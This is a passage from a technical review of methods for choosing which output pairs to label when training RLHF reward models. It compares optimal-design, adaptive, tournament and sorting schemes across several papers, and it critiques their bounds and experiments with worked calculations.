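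The theorem measures the loss on the worst prompt, while the average loss over all 10,000 prompts is 0.0009. A developer whose users send the same mix of prompts wouldn't notice an average loss that small, but the loss on the worst prompt matters to a developer worried about a rare and dangerous kind of request. The theorem also doesn't show that ordinary prompt sets resemble the one in the example. When many prompts share features, labels on some of them improve the predictions on the rest. The example no longer applies once the budget exceeds the number of prompts, because the collector can then label all of them.

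Das and colleagues propose an alternative, APO. In each round, it fits the weights to the labels collected so far and computes $\sqrt{z^\top H^{-1} z}$ for every pair of outputs to every prompt, where $H$ is the information matrix at the current fit plus a small constant on the diagonal. It then sends the pair with the largest value to an annotator, adds the label to the data and repeats. The final policy uses the average of the fitted weights from all rounds.

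They prove that the loss on the worst prompt is at most of order $d\sqrt{\kappa/T}$, ignoring logarithms and a factor for the length of the weight vector. Here $\kappa$ is the reciprocal of the least information any permitted pair could carry. In their example it is about $N^2$, or 100 million for 10,000 prompts, so the guarantee is useless at the budgets where random sampling fails. The algorithm still does well at those budgets. It reaches the odd prompt by its second query, because the feature differences alone make that prompt stand out, and the fit then needs only one label in favour of A from each kind of prompt to recover the true weights.

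### How APO did in tests

Das and colleagues tested a simplified version that replaces $H$ with the plain sum of $zz^\top$. The labels don't affect that sum, so this version chooses the same pairs whatever the annotators answer, which means the experiments test designed selection.

In the first experiment, GPT-2 completed film reviews from the IMDb dataset, and a sentiment classifier simulated an annotator who always preferred the more positive text. With 5,000 pairs available, a reward model trained on 250 chosen by APO was more accurate than one trained on 2,000 chosen at random. After reinforcement learning, the policy based on 500 APO-chosen pairs beat the policy based on 2,000 random pairs in 60% of comparisons, judged by the same classifier. The reward model therefore needed at most an eighth as many pairs with APO as with random selection, on a task with one simple criterion and a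 perfectly consistent annotator.

The other experiment used Anthropic's HH dataset, a public collection of human choices between chatbot outputs, with an existing reward model to measure the gaps. Das and colleagues deliberately overrepresented close pairs in the training pool because they expected random sampling to do poorly there. Pairs with gaps between −1 and 1 made up 56% of the pool, compared with about 43% of the data it was drawn from. APO's reward model was again more accurate than random sampling's. With 2,000 labels each, APO's policy won 60% of comparisons, scored by the same reward model that had measured the gaps. The size of this advantage may not carry over to a pool that hasn't been enriched with close pairs.

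### Fixing the whole dataset in advance

Scheid, Boursier and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Design for Reward Modeling in RLHF*, argue that waiting for each answer before choosing the next pair is impractical with human annotators. Before labeling begins, their method uses the full candidate pool to calculate what share of the labels each pair should get in a near-G-optimal design. Annotators then label $T$ pairs in those proportions, and the developer fits the weights once. The paper also describes a compromise in which pairs are labeled in several batches and the answers to one batch guide the choice of the next.

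They assume that rewards are linear in $d$ known features, and that the weight vector and every output's feature vector have length at most 1. The loss on the worst prompt is then at most of order $d/\sqrt{T}$, up to logarithmic factors. They also prove that any algorithm that labels $T$ pairs has a loss of at least this order on some pool. This result doesn't require the algorithm to choose its pairs in advance, so adaptive pairing can't improve the worst-case rate either.

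These matching bounds still differ by a factor of roughly 18,000 before logarithms, because the upper bound has a constant of 30 and the lower bound one of about 0.0017. A scheme that needed a tenth as many labels would be consistent with both. Both bounds also apply only with at least $d^2$ labels, which is about 590,000 for the 768 features of the smallest GPT-2 and 17 million for the 4,096 features of LLaMA 7B.

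Scheid and colleagues consider collectors who receive prompts one at a time and can choose only which two outputs to compare. They show that without assumptions about how the prompts arrive, no algorithm can guarantee that the worst-prompt loss shrinks to zero, even with two features. Like these collectors, the random collector in the example by Das and colleagues can choose outputs freely but lacks control over the prompts.

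### Choosing pairs for the final policy

Developers usually care more about average performance than about performance on the worst prompt. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, by Jiangze Han, Vineet Goyal and Will Ma, measures the loss in the penalised objective that the policy is trained on. Because generating another output is cheap and labelling a pair is expensive, they propose generating more outputs than annotators will ever compare, then picking the most informative pairs before labelling starts.

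For a policy trained with DPO on $n$ labels, they prove that the loss is at most

$$\frac{C}{n}\,\mathrm{tr}\!\left(I\,\Sigma^{-1}\right)$$

once $n$ is large enough. $\Sigma$ is the average of $zz^\top$ over the labelled pairs, up to a constant factor. $I$ is the policy's own Fisher information, which measures how strongly its output probabilities respond to each weight. A badly estimated weight thus costs little if the policy hardly depends on it. With $I$ replaced by the identity matrix, the criterion is A-optimality without the factor $p(1-p)$.

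The proof first shows that, near the best policy, an error in the weights reduces the objective roughly in proportion to the square of the error, with $I$ determining how much each direction counts. It then shows that the labels limit the squared error to about $\Sigma^{-1}/n$. For the lower bound, Han and colleagues show that no other way of using the same labels can beat the same trace by more than a constant factor, averaged over a range of possible weights. Because the loss is quadratic in the error, it falls as $1/n$, faster than the $1/\sqrt{T}$ of the worst-prompt bounds.

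The ideal design depends on the weights of the best policy, which nobody knows in advance. Han and colleagues use the weights of the starting policy instead, reasoning that the penalty keeps the final policy close to it. They prove that the resulting design is worse than the ideal one by at most a constant factor, which depends on how far apart the two policies are.

Han and colleagues tested the design on IMDb with GPT-2-large, using a sentiment classifier as the source of reward and giving each method 175 comparisons. They ran the prompt-selection task 30 times and the output-pair task 80 times. The baseline took the first 175 prompts or the first two outputs, which amounts to random pairing when the pool is freshly drawn. In both tasks, the design improved the trade-off between reward and distance from the starting policy. The theorem can't explain this improvement, because the number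 of labels it needs grows with the number of weights, and 175 labels can't determine even the 1,280 weights on GPT-2-large's features.

The HH test is harder to interpret. The pool held 160,800 pairs that people had already labelled, and the policy was Pythia-2.8B, an open language model. Han and colleagues compressed its features to 128 numbers and selected 50% or 60% of the pool (80,400 or 96,480 pairs). GPT-4.1 then compared the policy's outputs on 500 test prompts, at each of three sampling temperatures, with the outputs people had preferred. The selected data gave higher win rates in every case.

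But the baseline took the first pairs in the file. If the file is ordered by topic or source, the baseline misses whole kinds of prompts, and random selection would also beat it. Both policies also started from a model fine-tuned on the preferred outputs of the whole training split, so the labels of the unselected pairs had already influenced them. The test compares two subsets of an existing dataset and doesn't estimate how many labels someone collecting data from scratch would save.

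### When some pairs are already settled

The criteria so far treat uncertainty about a gap the same whether the gap is near zero or far from it. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, aim instead to predict the preferred output correctly for every pair in the pool. A pair whose gap lies somewhere between 1 and 5 then needs no more labels, despite the wide range, because the preferred output is already clear. More labels are needed only when the gap could have either sign, as when it lies between −0.2 and 0.3.

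Their design therefore divides each pair's uncertainty by the size of its gap. The difficulty of a pool is the best achievable value of

$$\rho^* = \min_{\text{design}} \; \max_{z} \; \frac{z^\top M^{-1} z}{(\theta^\top z)^2}$$

where $M$ is the information matrix per label. The number of labels their algorithm needs has a leading term proportional to $\rho^*$, up to logarithms. This makes the bound instance-dependent: it is small for an easy pool and large for a hard one, whereas a worst-case bound is the same for both. They also prove a lower bound for any method that reliably gets every pair right. It matches the leading term up to a constant that depends on the widest gap.

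A simple example shows how much this can matter. Suppose there are $d$ pairs, each with its own feature, and every gap is 1 except one, which is $\varepsilon$. A G-optimal rule spreads the labels almost evenly and needs on the order of $d/\varepsilon^2$ of them. Zhao and Jun also give a greedy rule, which always picks the pair with the largest margin of error minus estimated gap and needs on the order of $d + 1/\varepsilon^2$ labels. For 100 pairs and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, ignoring constants and logarithms, the G-optimal rule needs 10,000 labels and the greedy rule needs 200. As with ranking a fixed list, the saving comes from deciding a near-tie more efficiently, and the near-tie may not be worth deciding at all.

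The guarantee for the full algorithm also requires many labels. Standard margins of error are valid only for pairs chosen without regard to earlier labels, so after its adaptive rounds the algorithm discards the labels from those rounds and collects a new one for every pair it chose. It also collects a warm-up sample before the adaptive rounds. For 100 pairs with 15 features, gaps up to 1 and a 10% permitted chance of error, the published formula gives a warm-up of about 6 million labels. The greedy rule needs neither the warm-up nor the relabeling, but it has no comparable general guarantee.

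### If the features or the model are wrong

All four papers assume that the features are known and that the Bradley-Terry model is correct. Three assume linear rewards, while Han and colleagues allow smooth nonlinear rewards, which are approximately linear near the true weights.

Liu and colleagues describe how developers usually train all the parameters of a reward model together. The features then change during training, so an information matrix computed at the start gradually goes out of date. Zhao and Jun avoid this by freezing the language model and training only the last layer. Han and colleagues train the whole policy but calculate their design from the last-layer features of the starting model, so the calculation doesn't strictly cover their experiments.

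Missing features are a more basic problem. If two outputs differ only in a factual error that the features do not capture, $z$ is nearly zero and the design has no basis for selecting the pair. Random sampling would include such pairs at their natural rate. In the earlier example, designed selection finds the rare prompt only because the rare feature is known in advance.

A wrong reward formula causes a bias that more labels can't remove. Suppose people prefer longer answers only up to a point, so that the reward gap is 1 whether one answer is one unit longer or three units longer. A design that assumes reward is linear in length selects the three-unit pairs, because $zz^\top$ is nine times as large for them. The fitted reward is then a third per unit, which predicts that people choose the longer answer in a one-unit pair 58% of the time, when the true figure is 73%. If nine pairs in ten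 are one-unit pairs, a fit to random pairs predicts 67%, which is still wrong but closer for these common pairs.

A similar problem arises if annotators sometimes click carelessly. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a surprising answer on a lopsided pair, where one response is much better, is strong evidence that the gap in reward is small. Designs that favour large feature differences collect many such pairs. Both problems are reasons to keep some randomly drawn pairs in the dataset and to test the reward model on a separate random sample, though neither rules out designed selection.

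### How far selection gets without any answers

Adaptive pairing can improve on a fixed design by learning how informative each label is. When the goal is to minimise the variance of the weights or of the predicted gaps, the information matrix limits this improvement. If no gap exceeds 2, every label carries between 42% and 100% of the maximum information, so a design that ignores $p(1-p)$ needs at most 2.4 times as many labels as one made with full knowledge of the rewards. If no gap exceeds 1, the factor is at most 1.27, so adaptivity could save no more than 21% of the labels. With gaps of up to 4, the factor rises to 14, which is too loose a limit to be useful. There is no such limit when the goal is to get the sign of every gap right, because one very close pair can then use most of the budget.

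In simulations, Han and colleagues compared the design based on the starting policy with an ideal one based on the true weights, and the two gave almost identical losses. Uniform random pairs did worse, especially at small budgets in the version with features. Sampling outputs from the policy itself did worst, because a concentrated policy keeps producing the same few outputs. But the ideal design also left out $p(1-p)$, and in the version without features the rewards were close together by construction. Knowing the truth therefore had little chance to help, so the similar losses don't show that adaptivity is worthless.

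Zhao and Jun compared fixed and adaptive rules more directly on HH, using frozen features from a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, batches of 50 pairs and 50 repeated runs. They report that D-optimal design, which they say doesn't use the labels, did well early but improved little after that. The formula they print for it contains the current estimate, so it may have depended partly on the labels. Choosing the pairs with the smallest estimated gaps started slowly and ended close to the best. Their greedy rule, which combines the two signals, was ahead throughout.

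They then used the reward models to pick the best of eight outputs for each of 1,000 new prompts, with two larger reward models as judges. The greedy rule's advantage over D-optimal design was among the smaller advantages, and some of the confidence intervals in this test included zero.

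## Simulations with synthetic items: tournaments, sorting and information gain

In a simulation, the researcher assigns each item a true score, generates preference labels from a formula, and measures how closely the estimated scores match the true ones. *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos, 2025) tested random pairing, with scores fitted by the Bradley-Terry model, against adaptive schemes in this way. It reports that random pairing needed more than 17,500 labels to overtake an adaptive scheme that used fewer than 2,500. The adaptive scheme therefore used about 86% fewer labels, a much larger reduction than the information in close pairs can explain on a list like theirs.

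### The simulated list and its annotator

The list has 100 items, whose true scores come from a normal distribution with a mean of 1,000 and a standard deviation of 200. These are numbers in the style of chess ratings. The printed formula for the chance that A beats B is

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(v_A - v_B)/400}}$$

where $v_A$ and $v_B$ are the true scores. The simulated annotator can also declare a tie, with probability

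$$P(\text{tie}) = \tfrac{1}{3}\, e^{-|v_A - v_B|/\sigma}$$

Two equally good items therefore produce a win for A, a win for B and a tie equally often. If $\sigma$ is 200 points, equal to the spread of the scores, ties fall to 12% of answers at a gap of 200 points and 5% at 400. On random pairs, about one answer in seven is a tie. The win formula splits the remaining probability between A and B, and a tie counts as half a win for each.

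Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos measure success by the correlation between estimated and true scores. This measure does not penalize a method for getting the overall scale wrong if it gets the relative spacing of the items right.

They compare eight methods, each combining a way of forming pairs with a way of scoring items. Three use random pairs and score items by a Bradley-Terry fit, by counting wins, or by Elo. Two use a round robin, which compares every item with every other, and score items by counting wins or by Elo. The other three are tournaments scored by Elo: a Swiss tournament, a half-and-half mixture of random and Swiss rounds, and their own Swiss InfoGain.

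Elo updating changes an item's rating after each comparison, or after each round, by

$$K \times (\text{actual score} - \text{expected score})$$

The actual score is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. The expected score comes from the win formula at the current ratings, and $K$ caps the size of the change. An upset moves the ratings much more than an expected win does. The final Elo rating depends on the order in which the labels arrived, unlike a Bradley-Terry fit, which uses all the labels together.

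### One Swiss InfoGain round by hand

Chess organisers use Swiss tournaments when there are too many players for a round robin. In each round, players meet opponents with the same or nearly the same running score. Strong players soon face each other, and the organiser doesn't need to know anyone's strength in advance.

Swiss InfoGain begins with random pairs because all ratings start equal. In later rounds it scores each candidate pair by $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability that one item beats the other under the current ratings. This score is the Fisher information in one label, assuming the current ratings are correct. Annotators label the highest-scoring pairs and the method updates the ratings, repeating these steps until no informative pairs remain.

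In an example with $K = 40$, six outputs, A to F, all start at 1,000 points. In the first round, A beats B, C beats D, and E ties with F. Each output has an expected score of 0.5, so a win adds 20 points, a loss removes 20 and a tie changes nothing. A and C now have 1,020 points, E and F have 1,000, and B and D have 980.

In the second round, the pairs A–C, E–F and B–D have equal ratings and $p(1-p) = 0.25$, the maximum. Suppose A, E and D win. The ratings become:

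| A | E | C | D | F | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,040 | 1,020 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 980 | 960 |

Only C and D now have equal scores. The Swiss tournament, as published by Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos, compares only items with exactly equal scores, so it collects one label in the third round. Swiss InfoGain can also compare A–E and F–B. The items in each of these pairs are 20 points apart, which gives $p = 0.512$ and $p(1-p) = 0.2498$, almost the maximum of 0.25. Swiss InfoGain therefore collects three labels in this round.

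The information-gain rule was meant to rely less directly on Elo ratings, but it's hard to see how it does. Since $p(1-p)$ falls steadily as the rating gap widens, sorting pairs by information gives the same order as sorting them by closeness of rating. The practical difference from Swiss pairing is that small gaps are allowed. The rule also doesn't account for how reliable a rating is, so it treats an item with one label the same as an item with fifty if their ratings match.

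### The reported savings

In one experiment, Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos held the budget at about 550 labels, because the Swiss tournament stops by itself after 450 to 550. The exception was the round robins, which need all 4,950 pairs and reached a correlation of about 0.96. With random pairs, Bradley-Terry fitting beat Elo and win counting, and it also beat the mixture of random and Swiss rounds. The Swiss tournament and Swiss InfoGain did better still, and Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos describe Swiss InfoGain as better even than the round robins, with a ninth of the labels.

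The other experiment used budgets from 500 to 20,000 labels and averaged results over 100 random seeds. Swiss InfoGain used fewer than 2,500 labels on average. Round-robin counting needed more than 15,000 to beat it clearly, and Bradley-Terry on random pairs needed more than 17,500. Round-robin counting was best at the largest budgets, and Bradley-Terry on random pairs caught up with it only at 20,000.

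The two experiments give different label counts for Swiss InfoGain. If it also used up to 2,500 labels in the 550-label comparison, it had more than four times as many as the Bradley-Terry fit.

In every round, the printed algorithm computes $p(1-p)$ for all 4,950 pairs, sorts them, and has every one labelled before it updates any rating. Run as written, it would use about twice the reported total number of labels in a single round, and the sorting would have no effect. The version that produced the results must have limited the number of pairs. The text says that the method discards uninformative pairs, but the algorithm doesn't include the threshold, and the number of labels depends on it.

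### Comparing the saving with the ceiling

The maximum gain from choosing close pairs depends on the spread of the true scores on the logistic scale. Under the printed win formula, the standard deviation of 200 points is 0.5 on that scale. But Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos also state that an item with a 100-point lead wins 64% of the time and one with a 400-point lead about 90%, while the printed formula gives 56% and 73%. The usual Elo formula, which has 10 in place of $e$, gives 64% and 91%, and makes the standard deviation 1.15. The maximum gain is a factor of about 1.1 with the printed formula and 1.5 with the usual one, but the reported gain is a factor of seven.

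It helps to put this in terms of correlation. If $n$ labels are spread evenly over 100 items and each carries information $I$, the error variance of each score is roughly $50/(nI)$. For true scores with standard deviation $s$, a good fit should then give a correlation of about

$$\sqrt{\frac{s^2}{s^2 + 50/(nI)}}$$

| Labels | Pairs | Correlation with base $e$ | Correlation with base 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
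| 550 | Random | 0.62 | 0.84 |
| 550 | Every label at peak information | 0.64 | 0.89 |
| 2,500 | Random | 0.86 | 0.96 |
| 2,500 | Every label at peak information | 0.87 | 0.97 |
| 4,950 | Random | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| 17,500 | Random | 0.98 | 0.99 |

These approximations leave out ties. Even if every pair is perfectly matched, reaching 0.96 takes about 1,800 labels in base 10 and 9,400 in base $e$, so 550 labels shouldn't be enough on either scale. For Swiss InfoGain, 2,500 is the more believable count, but only if the scale is base 10.

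The table also implies that a well-fitted Bradley-Terry model should match 2,500 perfectly chosen labels with about 2,800 random ones in base $e$ or 3,700 in base 10. Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos found that theirs needed more than 17,500. Ties don't explain the difference. Evenly matched pairs tie most often, and scoring ties as half wins cuts the information from such a pair from 0.25 to 0.17. With the tie rule included, the ceilings are about 1.1 in base $e$ and 1.3 in base 10.

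This is a check on magnitude and doesn't refute the simulation, because the ceiling limits only the gain from choosing close pairs, and the experiment varied other things too.

One of them is the noise in the answers. Several of the printed algorithms, including the one for Swiss InfoGain, draw labels from the Bradley-Terry formula without dividing the scores by 400. If the code did this with scores that are typically hundreds of points apart, almost every answer other than a tie would be certain in advance, and adaptive schemes can save many comparisons when answers are that predictable. However, the description of the experiment refers to the scaled formula.

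### A possible weakness in the Bradley-Terry fit

Another candidate is the baseline, because the printed Bradley-Terry fit starts with all scores at zero and takes only 20 gradient steps of size 0.01. With 550 labels, each item takes part in 11 comparisons, and each step covers a little under 3% of the remaining distance to the best fit, so after 20 steps the scores have moved about 43% of the way.

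Stopping after 20 steps has a limited effect because the scores are already proportional to wins minus losses after the first step, which is a reasonable estimate, and correlation ignores the overall scale. With 2,500 labels the gradients are larger and 20 steps cover more than 90% of the distance, and with 17,500 they cover practically all of it. Too few steps could therefore distort the comparison at small budgets but can't explain a shortfall at large ones.

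More worryingly, the printed loop adds to the gradients at every step and never resets them. An optimiser that did this would oscillate around the best fit, and extra labels would not make it settle. The results came from the released code, which may well reset the gradients, so we can only suspect that they are affected.

The round-robin result supports the same conclusion. When every item is compared with every other equally often, counting wins gives the same order as a full Bradley-Terry fit, so counting has no advantage as an estimator. The round robin's only advantage over random pairing is balance, which helps little at these budgets. With 20,000 random pairs, each item takes part in about 400 comparisons, give or take 20, and this unevenness should waste less than 1% of the labels. If a Bradley-Terry fit needs 20,000 random labels to match about 15,000 labels from a round robin, the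 fit is probably losing information.

Even a small loss of correlation would produce a large difference in the number of labels needed, because the curve is flat at the top. In base 10, a good fit to random pairs needs about 3,500 labels for a correlation of 0.97 and 10,900 for 0.99. A flaw that lowers the correlation by 0.02 can therefore look like a threefold saving in labels.

The comparison between Elo on random pairs and Elo on Swiss pairs is better evidence for adaptive pairing. Both used about 500 labels and the same scoring method, and Swiss pairing did better. None of Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos's eight methods fits a Bradley-Terry model to the pairs that Swiss InfoGain chose. That result would be useful, because they present their methods as a way to collect data for training a Bradley-Terry reward model.

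### Repeated sorting

Maystre and Grossglauser turned their analysis of Quicksort into a practical scheme. The collector sorts the whole list repeatedly until the budget runs out, even if that happens in the middle of a sort. The collector then discards the sorted lists and fits a Bradley-Terry model to all the individual comparisons. Maystre and Grossglauser also tried Mergesort, which builds a sorted list by merging shorter ones.

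Maystre and Grossglauser's baselines were random pairing, fitted in the same way, and three adaptive rules that update a model after each label. Uncertainty sampling picks the pair with the closest estimated scores. The other two rules are Bayesian, meaning that they track how uncertain each score is. One picks the pair expected to reduce that uncertainty most, and the other picks the pair expected to change the estimates most. Error was measured by displacement, the total number of places by which items are out of position.

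On 200 synthetic items, all the adaptive schemes clearly beat random pairing at every budget. The Bayesian rules did best, with the sorting schemes slightly behind. But this list was very favourable to adaptive pairing, because the true scores were spread evenly over about 40 units of the logistic scale, which puts the ceiling on the gain at about 10. In further runs with ranges from 20 to 200 units, the gains were larger on the wider lists, where answers are less noisy, as expected from the ceiling.

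Two other tests used more realistic scores. One was based on a survey in which 5,000 people each ranked 10 of 100 kinds of sushi. Whenever a scheme requested a pair, the simulation drew one of the answers people had given for it. Adaptive schemes again did noticeably better than random pairing. The sorting schemes matched the Bayesian ones after the first complete sort, which took a little under 1,000 labels. Uncertainty sampling got steadily worse compared with the others as the budget grew, because it used more and more labels on a few pairs that were hard to separate.

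The other test used GIFGIF, a website where visitors choose which of two animated images better expresses an emotion. Maystre and Grossglauser fitted a Bradley-Terry model to 106,887 choices about happiness, covering 6,120 images, and drew synthetic labels from the model. Mergesort needed about half as many labels as random pairing to reach any given displacement. After a million labels, random pairing had 23% more displacement than Mergesort and 14% more than Quicksort.

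This saving of about half is easier to interpret than the 86%, because both methods were fitted the same way, the baseline was truly random pairing, and the spread of scores came from human choices. But the labels still followed the Bradley-Terry formula exactly, and displacement somewhat favours adaptive schemes because it depends on getting the order of close neighbours right.

On the same list, Maystre and Grossglauser tried comparing only items adjacent in the current ranking. After a million labels, the displacement was more than five times that of random pairing. If an early error puts an item far from its true place, comparisons with its new neighbours can move it only a little at a time. Sorting avoids this because each new sort begins with comparisons across the whole list.

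Sorting also takes much less computation. With 1,000 items, the Bayesian rules took 40 to 71 seconds to choose one pair, and the sorting schemes took less than a hundred-thousandth of a second. The sorting schemes have no settings to tune. For the competing rules, Maystre and Grossglauser reported the settings that turned out best, which a collector couldn't know in advance.

### Why Quicksort did poorly in the 2025 study

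Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos also tried Quicksort but left it out of their figures because it did much worse than the other methods. They don't explain the result, but a likely reason is that they scored the items after each sort with a Borda count, which in their paper means a score based on the number of wins. Maystre and Grossglauser would instead have refitted the model to all the comparisons.

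Quicksort doesn't give items equal numbers of comparisons. With 100 items, it compares the first one it picks as a reference with all 99 others. If that item is average, it wins about 50 times. The second-best item might win nearly all of its comparisons but have only a dozen of them, so counting wins would rank the average item far above the second-best. A Bradley-Terry fit avoids this mistake because it accounts for how many comparisons each item had and against which opponents.

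If the Borda count instead meant awarding points for an item's place in the sorted list, the problem would be milder, but the method would still discard information. In Maystre and Grossglauser's simulation with 200 items, combining the sorted lists by a voting rule gave worse rankings than fitting the model to the underlying comparisons.

The normal list in the 2025 study is also less suited to sorting. A sorting algorithm infers most of the order. If A beats the reference item and B loses to it, the algorithm places A above B. On the 200-item list with scores spread over 40 units, the weaker item wins only about 3% of random comparisons, so these inferences are usually right. On the normal list, excluding ties, the weaker item wins about 26% of random comparisons in base 10 and 37% in base $e$. The 550-label budget may also have run out before the first sort was complete.

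### Maximising expected information gain

*Active Sampling for Pairwise Comparisons via Approximate Message Passing and Information Gain* (Mikhailiuk, Wilmot and colleagues, 2020) introduces ASAP, a method designed for experiments on image and video quality. ASAP keeps an estimate of every item's score and the uncertainty of that estimate. For each candidate pair, A and B, it calculates how much the estimates would change if A won and if B won, then averages the two amounts, weighted by the probability of each result. This average is the expected information gain, and ASAP gives priority to pairs for which it is large.

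ASAP's rule has a similar name to the one in Swiss InfoGain, but the calculation is different. Suppose A and B have had one label each, C and D have had fifty each, and both pairs have equal estimated scores. Swiss InfoGain gives the two pairs equal priority, while ASAP gives A and B higher priority because another label would change their estimates much more.

When ASAP chose pairs one at a time, it compared some items far more often than others, which made its estimates worse as labels accumulated. Mikhailiuk and colleagues therefore select pairs in batches. Each batch connects all the items with as few pairs as possible (99 for 100 items), chosen for high information gain, so every item is compared at least once per batch.

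The simulations used lists of 20 items, with true scores drawn evenly from a narrow, medium or wide range, and each ran 100 times. The same procedure estimated the scores for every selection method, so any differences came from the choice of pairs. ASAP gave the smallest score errors on all three lists. Quicksort and the Swiss system had larger errors than all the methods based on information gain, but those methods had no clear advantage over sorting in rank correlation. A collector who needs only the order would therefore gain less from ASAP than one who also needs the distances between items.

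ASAP mostly compared items with similar scores on the medium and wide lists, but it compared all pairs about equally often on the narrow list. This is consistent with the ceiling, which is close to 1 for a narrow list.

Mikhailiuk and colleagues simulated comparisons of 200 items with the medium range. To bring the typical error in the scores down to 0.15, Hybrid-MST, an earlier adaptive method, needed 10,550 comparisons. ASAP needed 7,065, or 33% fewer. With 20 items, they estimated 40 minutes of annotator time for ASAP and 120 for Hybrid-MST, assuming five seconds per comparison. ASAP also did better when they drew the answers from existing human comparisons of images and videos.

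None of the tested methods picks pairs at random, so the saving of a third is relative to another adaptive method and can't be added to a saving over random pairing from a different study. The ceiling for the medium range is about 1.7, so choosing close pairs would by itself save at most about 40% compared with well-fitted random pairs.

### Unseen outputs and real mistakes

In all these simulations, an item is just a number with a score attached, so they test only the scoring of a fixed list. Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos acknowledge that a reward model must also spread what it learns from the labels over every step or token that the policy produces, but they leave this to the usual Bradley-Terry training.

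With 2,500 labels, Swiss InfoGain compares each of 100 outputs about 50 times. Someone collecting labels to train a reward model would more likely compare 5,000 outputs once each. Rough evidence about 5,000 outputs may help a reward model more than very precise scores for 100.

Apart from ties, the simulated mistakes also follow the formula that the estimator assumes, and each is independent of the rest. Real mistakes may not, which could make adaptive pairing look better or worse. If 5% of answers are random clicks, an evenly matched pair loses about 10% of its information and a pair with a reward gap of 4 loses about 60%, so careless annotators strengthen the case for close pairs. But an annotator who can't tell two outputs apart may choose the longer one. This habit can decide the label on close pairs, and an adaptive scheme collects many more of those.

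## Experiments on which reward gap to choose, with models as annotators

Simulations that use only numbers can't show whether better-chosen pairs lead to a better reward model or policy. Researchers therefore also run experiments with real prompts and outputs, in which an existing model supplies the preference labels. The results of three such experiments differ on which pairs are worth labelling. One set of results supports choosing pairs with small reward gaps, another supports moderate gaps with wide coverage, and the third supports large gaps.

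### Small gaps

In *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal*, Yang, Cui and colleagues (2024) chose pairs of outputs to which the policy itself gave nearly equal rewards. A policy trained with DPO can act as its own reward model, because its reward for an output depends on how much more likely training has made that output. If training doubled the probability of one output and left another's unchanged, the reward gap between them is $\ln 2$, or about 0.69, before scaling by $\beta$.

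The experiment started from LLaMA-3-8B, trained on 10,000 examples from UltraFeedback. This policy wrote eight outputs for each of 20,000 new prompts, giving 28 possible pairs per prompt. The selection rule calculated the policy's reward gap for all 28 pairs and sent the pair with the smallest gap to the simulated annotator, a reward model called PairRM. The random baseline used the first two outputs. After another round of DPO, the policy answered the prompts of AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of general requests. PairRM and GPT-4 each judged its answers against GPT-4's.

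Choosing pairs with the smallest reward gap gave consistently higher win rates than choosing at random, and choosing those with the largest gap gave lower ones. Yang and colleagues also took one random pair per prompt and ranked these pairs by gap across the whole dataset. Adding the 5,000 pairs with the largest gaps to the 15,000 with the smallest made the trained policy noticeably worse.

Their explanation is that a small gap marks a pair the policy is uncertain about or hasn't yet learned from, while a large gap marks one where its preference is already firm. The policy's preference matched PairRM's choice on 55% of the smallest-gap pairs and 63% of the largest-gap pairs. This fits the explanation, but PairRM's choice still differed from the policy's preference on more than a third of the largest-gap pairs.

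The difference grew when the process ran for three rounds, each with 10,000 prompts and 5,000 labels. The policy trained on random pairs improved for one or two rounds and then declined, while the policy trained on pairs with small reward gaps kept improving.

Yang and colleagues also recommend spending more of the budget in early rounds, because a better early policy writes better outputs for the later ones. They tested this by dividing 30,000 prompts among the rounds in three ways:

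| Prompts in rounds 1, 2 and 3 | Win rate, judged by PairRM | Win rate, judged by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000, 10,000, 15,000 | 19.06% | 12.05% |
| 10,000 each | 19.57% | 13.11% |
| 15,000, 10,000, 5,000 | 19.41% | 13.49% |

The evidence for early spending is weak. PairRM slightly favoured the even split over early spending, while GPT-4 favoured early spending by about three wins on the benchmark's 805 prompts. The evidence against saving most of the budget for the end is somewhat stronger.

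### Moderate gaps with wide coverage

*Reviving The Classics* applies D-optimal design to reward models. Its reward model passes a numerical summary of a prompt and output through three hidden layers, then computes the reward as a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's values. The method treats these values as the known features $\phi$ of a linear model and calculates Fisher information from them.

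Finding the batch with the largest determinant would mean checking an impossible number of combinations. The method instead calculates how much the determinant would change if each candidate pair counted slightly more or less, and picks the pairs with the largest effect. This gives the same order as ranking the pairs by

$$\hat p(1-\hat p)\; z^\top M^{-1} z$$

where $\hat p$ is the predicted chance that the first output wins, $z$ is the difference between the outputs' features, and $M$ is the information matrix for all the candidates together. Suppose the candidates cover every direction equally, so that $M$ has no effect on the order. Four invented pairs then compare as follows:

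| Pair | Predicted gap | Squared feature distance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near copies | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Different but evenly matched | 0.1 | 6 | 1.50 |
| Different, with one moderately better | 2 | 6 | 0.63 |
| Very different, with one far better | 5 | 30 | 0.20 |

A rule that selects only for small gaps can't distinguish the first two pairs, although the second is over a hundred times more informative. A rule that maximizes the gap picks the last pair. The paper describes its target as moderate gaps, but the formula scores evenly matched outputs higher if their features differ enough. Moderate gaps are a compromise for pools where large feature differences usually come with some difference in reward.

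The shortcut scores each pair separately, so two almost identical pairs get almost identical scores and can both end up in the same batch. Smaller batches should reduce this redundancy, and the D-optimal methods worked better with them in the experiments. A variant called past-aware D-optimal design also adds the information from earlier labels to $M$, so it gives lower scores to pairs that resemble those already labelled.

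The experiments used Anthropic's collections of prompts about helpfulness and harmlessness, with outputs from two Gemma models and LLaMA-3-8B. In each round, the team drew 500 prompts with ten outputs each and used the selection rules to pick 125 to 1,000 pairs for labelling from 20,000 candidates. The team then retrained the reward model. Existing reward models, which the paper calls golden, labelled the pairs and also supplied the correct answers for the tests.

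The paper compares eight methods for choosing pairs, including random choice, the smallest reward gap, the largest reward gap and feature coverage alone. One test measured how well the reward model ranked 500 outputs for the same prompt, and another measured the golden reward of the output it ranked first. Across five runs, the two D-optimal methods did best and varied least. The paper plots the results as curves and doesn't convert them into a percentage of labels saved.

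### Comparing outputs to different prompts

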